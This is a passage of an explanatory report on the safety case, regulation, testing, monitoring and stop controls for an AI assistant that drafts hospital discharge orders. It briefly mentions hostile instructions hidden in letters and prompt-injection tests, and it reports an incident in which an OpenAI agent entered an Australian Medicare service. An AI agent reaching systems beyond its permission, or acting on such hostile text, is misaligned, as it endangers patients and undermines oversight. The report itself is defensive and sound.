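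But her review is still one fallible check. If one draft in 100 is harmful and the hospital will accept one harmful order in 10,000, she has to stop 99% of the harmful drafts. The doctors in these experiments caught a far smaller share of errors, although they were answering test questions under artificial conditions. She may also miss the same errors the assistant does, because both are likely to accept a wrong draft that has a convincing source.

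The hospital can measure her catch rate by adding known errors to the drafts she reviews, with software that stops those drafts from reaching the pharmacy. The errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, including some with plausible citations, and staff should know that the test exists. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which may help keep her attentive but could make her measured catch rate higher than her usual one. If she catches 40 of 50, her true rate is probably between 66% and 90%. Even at 90%, one harmful draft in ten would get through, and the hospital would need another check or an assistant that makes far fewer harmful drafts.

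## What must be shown before such a system is trusted with critical work?

Before trusting such a system with critical work, an organisation should show that the whole system, including its checks and human reviewers, keeps harm below a limit the organisation set in advance. As of December 2026, the law often doesn't require this. The European Union has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI until at least December 2027, and US law exempts some software that only advises health professionals. The hospital therefore has to decide largely for itself what evidence its discharge assistant needs. At the rates assumed below, the assistant only just meets the target of one harmful order in 10,000 discharges.

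### The European Union's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other duties, for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
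| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act | Employment, education, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the same dates in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A public agency that uses an agent to decide benefit claims therefore has another year before these duties apply, but other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

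Systems already on sale get further relief. If a supplier lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The recital that explains this rule doesn't address whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change. This matters for a hospital assistant because its software could look identical after the supplier replaces the model that writes the orders.

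The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A system that serves only efficiency or convenience does not have a safety function. A supplier might describe the discharge assistant that way, but that description alone should not decide whether it is a safety component, because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people's health.

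### Advice that US device rules exempt

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes certain software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on the exclusion. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out its four conditions:

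1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations but doesn't direct the decision.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

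Software that gives a single answer fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. An example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

How the FDA treats software can depend on urgency. The FDA would take the same approach to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few routine measurements, but it would regulate a version that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Its reason is that automation bias gets worse when a doctor has little time to consider other evidence.

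Under these conditions, the hospital's assistant might not be regulated if it only drafted orders and showed a pharmacist the evidence. It probably could not meet the third and fourth conditions if it submitted orders without a professional's decision.

The fourth condition covers what the software allows a professional to review, but not how well the professional reviews it. The dermatologists who used CORA could read the passages it cited, and many still changed a right answer to a wrong one. An exemption therefore does not show that a hospital's reviewers will catch errors.

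### Proposals for generative AI and agents

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices rates risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Some advice can therefore be riskier than some actions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the paper, in which advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, while prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat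 ranks lower than starting emergency treatment for a stroke.

The paper proposes that manufacturers test the finished product as they intend to deploy it, because testing the language model alone is not enough. The tests would include checks that the product can calculate doses for patients with weak kidneys, resist prompt injection, recognise tool errors and stop for human approval before taking an irreversible action. The FDA asks whether agents need additional evaluation and oversight but, as Covington notes, does not propose a separate framework for them.

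The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is monitored more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also expects the change to save companies money.

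This argument is good for errors that are frequent, visible and easy to correct, but much weaker for rare and serious ones. The first patients bear the risk while evidence accumulates, and monitoring can't record harm that nobody notices. The FDA has a lot of conflicting advice to consider. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments on the paper.

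MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on sale uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics names a product, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical decisions. A hospital could copy this division by having ordinary software calculate any dose that follows a written rule.

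### Advice from security agencies

Two sets of joint government advice deal with AI in critical services, but neither is binding. CISA and its partners published the guidance on industrial plants in December 2025. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI's risks, check that there is a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies warn that a model can become less accurate when a production process changes, that false alarms can distract operators, and that staff can lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

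The May 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. They would limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and they consider current evaluation methods so incomplete that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containing harm ahead of efficiency.

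Current practice already goes beyond that limit. Companies sell agents that carry out clinical tasks, and Utah has allowed an AI system to prescribe. Preparing discharge medication is not low-risk. A hospital that followed the advice strictly could still use a language model to help a pharmacist find information, but it would not let an agent submit the orders.

### The cost of refusing a useful system

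Refusing to use a system can also harm people. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. TechBuzz News (2026) reports that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity and that officials hope to reduce the delays that cause missed doses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but that doesn't affect whether its point is valid.

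The harm from refusing the assistant depends on how well the hospital's staff do the work now. Suppose they produce three harmful orders per 10,000 discharges and the assistant would produce one. With 73,000 discharges a year, refusing the assistant would lead to about 15 more harmful orders annually. If the assistant's true rate were five instead, using it would lead to about 15 more. The hospital can't tell which case it is in until it measures both rates using the same definition of harm.

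The argument for access is strongest where patients would otherwise get no care, and weaker in a hospital whose pharmacists already do the work, especially since much of the benefit may come from advice rather than independent action. The tool that reduced errors in Penda's Kenyan clinics reviewed clinicians' decisions and did not act on its own. So the security agencies' limit seems too strict as a permanent rule, but it is a sensible starting point for an organisation that hasn't yet gathered its own evidence.

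### A safety case for the whole system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It must cover the documents, memory, tools, checks and staff as well as the model. The hospital's case could have six parts.

| Part | What the hospital would write |
| --- | --- |
| Stated use | Discharge orders for adults on named wards, excluding listed medicines |
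| Hazards | A wrong, missing, duplicated or late order that could injure a patient |
| Controls | Current records and guidelines, limited permissions, an automatic check, a pharmacist's approval |
| Evidence | Measured error rates, the share of errors each control catches, and tests with tool faults and hostile text |
| Safe state | The ordering system holds the order and a named pharmacist takes over |
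| Changes that trigger reassessment | A new model, prompt, tool, document collection, memory design, ward or staffing level |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding hazards. Analysts use it to look for dangerous interactions between people, software and equipment, including those that occur when each component works as designed. They list the actions that control the process and ask when each would be unsafe. An action may be dangerous if it happens, if it fails to happen, or if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A continuous action can also be dangerous if it stops too soon or goes on too long.

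For the action "submit the order", this reveals hazards that a test of the model's answers would miss. A correct order for a blood thinner is unsafe if it arrives twice, or after the patient has gone home without the medicine. It is also unsafe if the assistant submits it just before a doctor records a new bleeding problem. In that last case, the model, the ordering system and the doctor may all have acted correctly, so the hospital needs a rule to check the record again when it changes.

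Holding an order is safe only for a limited time. A patient who needs a blood thinner could be harmed if the order waits overnight for a pharmacist. The safety case has to specify how long each kind of order can wait and who will deal with it. If the hospital cuts its pharmacy staff, it has to reassess the case even if the software hasn't changed.

Reassessing the system after a change doesn't always require repeating every test. Before the first change, when nobody is yet under pressure to approve it, the hospital should write down what each kind of change requires.

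### The hospital's calculation

The four steps introduced at the start give a 93.64% chance that an order is right, so 6.36% are faulty. Suppose an automatic check catches 75% of the faulty orders, a pharmacist catches 70% of those that remain, and 2% of the faulty orders that get past both would harm a patient. The rate of harmful orders is:

0.0636 × (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.70) × 0.02 ≈ 0.000095

This is about 0.95 per 10,000 discharges, just below the target of one. If the pharmacist catches only 40% of what the check missed, the rate doubles and the case fails.

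| Orders per 10,000 discharges | Pharmacist catches 70% | Pharmacist catches 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty before any check | 636 | 636 |
| Faulty after the automatic check | 159 | 159 |
| Faulty after the pharmacist's review | 48 | 95 |
| Harmful | 0.95 | 1.9 |

The passing result has almost no margin. With the other figures unchanged, the case fails if the pharmacist's catch rate falls below 68.6%, if the automatic check's catch rate falls below 73.8%, or if more than 2.1% of the remaining faulty orders are harmful. The assumption that errors at different steps are independent matters less. Even if no two errors affected the same patient, 6.5% of orders would be faulty and the harmful rate would be 0.98 per 10,000.

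A test of the pharmacist can easily give the wrong figure. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors that the automatic check also catches, but 40% of those it misses because they are harder to see. Her average over all errors is 70%:

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

A hospital that used this average in the calculation would wrongly conclude that the system passes. The hospital should therefore test her on errors that the automatic check has missed.

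Such a thin margin also takes a lot of testing to prove. If the pharmacist caught 70% of planted errors, the hospital would need nearly 3,000 planted errors to show with 95% confidence that her true rate was above 68.6%. If she caught 80%, about 60 would be enough. Improving a control can therefore take much less work than proving that a barely adequate one works. The 2% figure is even harder to establish, because only about one faulty order a day gets past both controls. A year's work would produce roughly 350 such orders, of which seven would be harmful.

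The calculation also assumes that the check and the pharmacist can both catch errors made during submission. If they covered only the draft, they would miss about 47 submission errors per 10,000 orders. At the same 2% rate of harm, these would add 0.94 harmful orders and bring the total to about 1.8. The ordering system should therefore hold each order, including any duplicate, until its recorded version has passed the check and the pharmacist has approved it.

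If tests showed that the pharmacist caught only 40% of errors, the hospital could improve the automatic check until it caught 87%. It could also narrow the assistant's stated use. Suppose high-risk medicines make up a fifth of the orders and cause 80% of the harm. Leaving them to pharmacists would reduce the assistant's harmful orders from 1.9 to about 0.4 per 10,000 discharges. At 15 minutes each, the 40 high-risk orders a day would take ten hours of staff time. The hospital would also still have to count the pharmacists' own errors.

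These averages don't cover every hazard. One wrong guideline could affect dozens of patients on the same day, and a letter containing hostile instructions could cause an error designed to pass the checks. The safety case needs separate evidence for such events, including tests of what the assistant can do when the model follows a hostile instruction.

### Staged release in Utah

Utah's October 2026 prescribing pilot shows how a system can gain independence in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Nolla Health service whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

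The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. Utah has not certified that the system is safe. Other laws still apply, and patients who are physically harmed can seek remedies under them. The Utah Department of Commerce presents such agreements as a way to collect evidence before making policy.

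If no case results in harm, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the harm rate, at 95% confidence. The limit is about 3% after 100 cases and about 0.6% after 500. A rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 harmful prescriptions per 10,000, which is 60 times the hospital's target. These limits hold only if someone follows the patients long enough to notice harm.

In the first 100 cases, a physician can correct a bad prescription before the patient receives it, so an absence of harm is evidence about the AI and the physician together. To learn about the AI alone, Nolla would have to count every prescription the physician changed or rejected. In the next 400 cases, a review can reveal an error only after the AI has made its decision.

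This amount of evidence may be reasonable for mild acne treatments, where most mistakes would probably do limited and reversible harm, but it would be far too little for blood thinners. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the earlier Doctronic pilot required more cases. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% of the rest. In each class, 250 clean cases would rule out a harm rate above about 1.2%. If a fault affected one renewal in 1,000, the later sample would include a faulty case only about once per 10,000 renewals.

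Not all of Utah's doctors accepted this approach. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The hospital could reduce the risk to patients by starting with methods from the FDA's paper. It could run the assistant on past discharges, then on current ones with its drafts hidden from staff, before letting it prepare real orders for a pharmacist's approval. But at the assumed rates, it could not move on to Utah's final stage and drop the pharmacist's approval, because 159 faulty orders per 10,000 would get past the automatic check and about 3.2 of them would be harmful. The hospital would need a better assistant or a better check before removing her approval, even after many months without an accident.

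### Logs, monitoring and the power to stop

The hospital needs a log that staff can use to trace how an order was produced and find others with the same fault. For each order, it should record the versions of the model and instructions, the passages and memories in the context, every tool call and its result, the result of the check, and the pharmacist's decision. If a guideline turns out to be wrong, staff can then search for every patient whose order used it.

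The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and scattered across several components, which makes it hard to work out who or what caused an error. They recommend unified logs that agents can't alter, with a person reviewing any request to delete records. The logs will also contain sensitive patient data, so the hospital has to restrict who can read them.

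Counting harmful orders is too slow for daily monitoring, because a system that meets the target produces only about one every 50 days. The automatic check gives faster information. At the assumed rates, it stops nine or ten faulty drafts a day, so a rise to 19 would be noticeable within a day or two. A sudden fall should also be investigated, since it could mean the assistant has improved or the check has stopped working. Running a few known errors through the check every day would help staff tell which.

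In the EU, suppliers of high-risk systems will need a monitoring plan. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the 2026 changes kept this duty but removed a planned mandatory template. The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027.

Hospitals and suppliers also need to report incidents to each other. OpenAI took 83 days to notify the Australian agency whose Medicare service its agent had entered, which is far too long when other systems may have the same fault. The hospital's contract could require the supplier to report safety incidents within 24 hours and to announce model changes in advance. Staff should report errors that a check caught in time, because these are much more common than injuries and can reveal the same weakness.

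When a pharmacist misses an error, the investigation should find out why. The security agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method related to STPA that looks for causes throughout a system. It might show that the pharmacist had 54 seconds per order, that the screen hid the date of a kidney test, or that managers had raised the number of discharges without reassessing the safety case.

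The pharmacist on duty should be able to stop the assistant without asking a manager or the supplier. The stop control has to revoke the assistant's access to the ordering system, because telling the model to stop only adds text to its context. The ordering system should also hold requests in progress, because an order could otherwise take effect after the assistant has stopped.

The hospital should decide beforehand what will trigger a stop. A system exactly at the target would produce four or more harmful orders in 10,000 discharges only about 2% of the time, so four in 50 days would be strong evidence that it no longer meets the target. But the hospital should not wait for four injuries before acting. After the first, it could suspend the type of order involved, search the log for similar cases and have pharmacists prepare those orders by hand. It should let the assistant resume them only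 after someone has found the cause, tested the correction and updated the safety case.
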